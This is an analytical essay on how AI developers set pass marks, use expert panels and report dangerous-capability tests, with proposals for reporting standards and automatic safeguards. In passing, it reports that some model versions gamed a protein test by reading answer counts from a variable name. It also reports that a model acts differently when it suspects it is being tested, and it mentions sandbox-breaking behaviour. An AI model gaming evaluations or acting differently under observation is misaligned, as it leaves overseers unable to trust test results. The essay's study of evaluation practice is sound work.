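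Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because their makers might not have fixed the flaws.

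Irregular, an outside security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings could be right, since the companies used different targets and perhaps different definitions of "hardened", but readers can't check this without the product names and settings. OpenAI also doesn't explain how success against one browser and one operating system, together with its benchmark results and Irregular's, shows that Astra can break into "many" hardened systems of "all severity levels".

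OpenAI's judgement was on the cautious side, and the extra security work delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which makes exaggeration less likely. But a company that sells security tools can also benefit when people think its tools are powerful. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.1 Terra as Critical, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the same rating for a model that OpenAI sells to selected security customers.

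### Experts also set the pass marks

Expert elicitation can shape an evaluation before anyone reviews the results. For three new biology tests, OpenAI chose pass marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It says the marks are preliminary and were difficult to set. On one test, which involves predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.60. OpenAI doesn't publish the experts' individual answers, so readers can't tell whether most suggested a mark near 0.60 or their suggestions ranged widely, say from 0.3 to 0.9.

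Anthropic and OpenAI both use tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, that measure how well a model predicts the assembly of a harmless virus's shell. Anthropic counts a result as notable if its model beats a simple use of an existing protein model. OpenAI's threshold is a correlation of 0.600 between predictions and laboratory results. On OpenAI's version, the same protein model scores 0.288 and Astra scores 0.528. Astra therefore missed OpenAI's threshold but would have passed one like Anthropic's. The tests aren't identical, and OpenAI gives its model thousands of worked examples, which may justify a higher threshold. Even so, someone had to judge whether beating the existing tool was worrying enough.

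Counting refusals as correct answers can also change a result. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a pass mark of 80%, Astra scored 63.3%, but 90% on OpenAI's adjusted score, which treats every refusal as correct. With the adjustment, Astra passed three of the four tests for OpenAI's High level in biology, rather than two. OpenAI treats the model as High, but says that laboratory trials with human participants might eventually change that conclusion.

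### What the rules require

Developers can choose to follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Anthropic lists the code among the regimes that its compliance policy addresses.

Developers who sign the chapter agree to gather "model-independent information", meaning evidence that doesn't come from testing the model. Suggested methods include expert interviews and panels, literature reviews, incident data and forecasts. Developers also have to run state-of-the-art model evaluations and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a category such as "moderate", so a developer can comply without risk calculations like those described earlier.

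The Code expects both kinds of evidence, but it sets much more detailed standards for evaluations than for panels. Developers must normally include independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A developer sends its full report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary, so the regulator can examine steps that other readers have to take on trust.

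In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses similar issues in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance whose second public draft dates from January 2025. NIST advises developers to identify likely threats early, measure the risk of misuse, and deploy a model only once they have that risk under control. Neither the Code nor the draft contains a formula for weighing an expert panel's concerns against reassuring benchmark results, so developers have to devise their own.

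### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read a benchmark score and, for some tests, run the questions again, but many of the most informative tests in both system cards use unpublished data to avoid contamination. Outsiders can't repeat those tests, just as they can't repeat an expert's judgement, but a regulator with access to the model and the data could rerun them and would probably get a similar result. The best check on a chemist's rating is to show the same conversations to other chemists, who may disagree for good reasons.

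Weapons experts often have good reasons to stay anonymous. Readers don't need their names, but they do need to know how the developer found the experts, what qualified them, how many declined and how much they were paid. The national security survey described earlier reported the number of invitations and the payment offered without identifying anyone. Anthropic describes its red-teamers only by field, such as virology and chemical defence, and OpenAI gives little more than the number of experts in its survey.

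Payment matters because a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Access can create the same pressure without payment, since a developer chooses who sees its next model. OpenAI doesn't say who paid for the tests by Irregular and SecureBio in its account of them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, sets rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication for four other outside organisations, which assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models. Similar rules would suit experts who judge misuse risk.

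Developers also choose which results to publish. OpenAI is retiring a protein test partly because some versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test's software. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can evade the screening of DNA orders, because it doubts that high scores mean the designs would work. Both companies explained their reasons and published final results, so readers can judge whether they are dropping the tests because of flaws or because the results were inconvenient. Readers can't make that judgment about a test that a developer ran and never mentioned.

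### A reporting standard for tests, and one for panels

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, written to make such gaps visible. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test could still score well. There is no full equivalent for expert panels, but most of the checklist's items could easily be adapted for them. The last column of this table lists proposed contents for such a standard.

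| STREAM heading | What developers report about a benchmark | Equivalent for an expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer | The exact question, including the attacker, the harm and the time period |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, who graded and how far they agreed | The number of experts, their qualifications, how organisers chose them, how many declined, and their payment and other interests |
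| Model elicitation | The version tested, the safeguards switched on and the methods used to get its best performance | The model version and test results that experts saw, and how long they had to study them |
| Model performance | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | Each anonymous estimate before and after discussion, with its range and the rule for combining them |
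| Baseline | Human scores and how the developer obtained them, or a reason for having none | Experts' estimates of the risk without the model, and their accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, predictions about future scores, the time allowed for review and any notable disagreements | The same items, plus the minority's reasons and any advice the developer rejected |

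Anthropic's card covers elicitation and baselines fairly well. It identifies the model version used in each test, notes that refusals lowered some scores, and compares the RNA results with human results. It is weaker on which results would have changed its conclusion, since the model exceeded several thresholds for notable ability and the conclusion stayed the same. Under STREAM, developers are also expected to state whether they set such conditions in advance. This matters even more for expert panels, because experts' comments are easier to reinterpret afterwards than scores.

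Some of the missing information would be dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave it out of the public report, show it to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and publish that body's statement. For Astra, such a body could confirm that the browser was the current release with its normal protections. For Mythos 5.1, it could read the red-teamers' conversations and say whether the weaknesses were as serious as Anthropic reported. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside organisations that tested Anthropic's next model before its November release. Testing alone would not replace this kind of review, because a group can test a model without seeing the private evidence behind the developer's verdict.

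### Should a test result trigger action automatically?

A company could commit in advance to treating any model that passes certain tests as having crossed a threshold. Such a rule would be hard to relax quietly when a launch is near, and outsiders could check compliance by reading the scores. However, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on clear-cut capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of one of the company's system cards. That month, the blogger thezvi agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with Anthropic's decision to release that model, but wrote that the company's process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a more capable model.

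Opponents of automatic rules can point to Mythos 5.1. If beating Anthropic's lower marks on the RNA and virus-shell tests had automatically meant crossing CB-2, the company would have declared a capability that even critical outside reviewers doubt the model has. Using several tests doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Suppose a company has four tests, each with an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous model and a 10% chance of flagging a safe one, and that their errors are independent:

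| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test is enough | 99.8% | 34% |
| At least three tests | 82% | 0.4% |
| All four tests | 41% | 0.01% |

Someone has to choose between these rules, and a company that wanted to avoid delays could choose the last one. An automatic trigger therefore moves the judgement earlier, which is still an improvement because the people choosing the rule don't yet know which product it will delay.

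The case for leaving the decision to experts is strongest when the tests are weak or out of date, as with OpenAI's decision on Astra. A rule that required an outside tester to see a successful attack on a fully hardened target would have left Astra below Critical, because Irregular, the outside tester, saw none. OpenAI's experts had better evidence from their own tests and acted on it. Experts may also need to correct for models that behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 does this more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2.

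A developer that can use its discretion to be stricter than the tests can also be more lenient, and outsiders will often see only the final decision. Experts employed by the developer may be honest and still accept reassuring evidence more readily in the week before a launch. Their judgement deserves more trust if the developer publishes how they reached it and lets someone with no stake in the release check it.

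A rule could combine the two approaches by having test results switch on safeguards automatically and letting only a documented review by people who don't profit from the release switch them off. Both companies already take some precautions before they are sure they need them, as OpenAI did with Astra in August and Anthropic did with its extra biology safeguards for Mythos 5.1.

This caution burdens legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If a review like that took a year instead of a few weeks, many biologists would lose a useful tool with no gain in safety. A one-way rule therefore needs a deadline for the review and enough independent experts to meet it.
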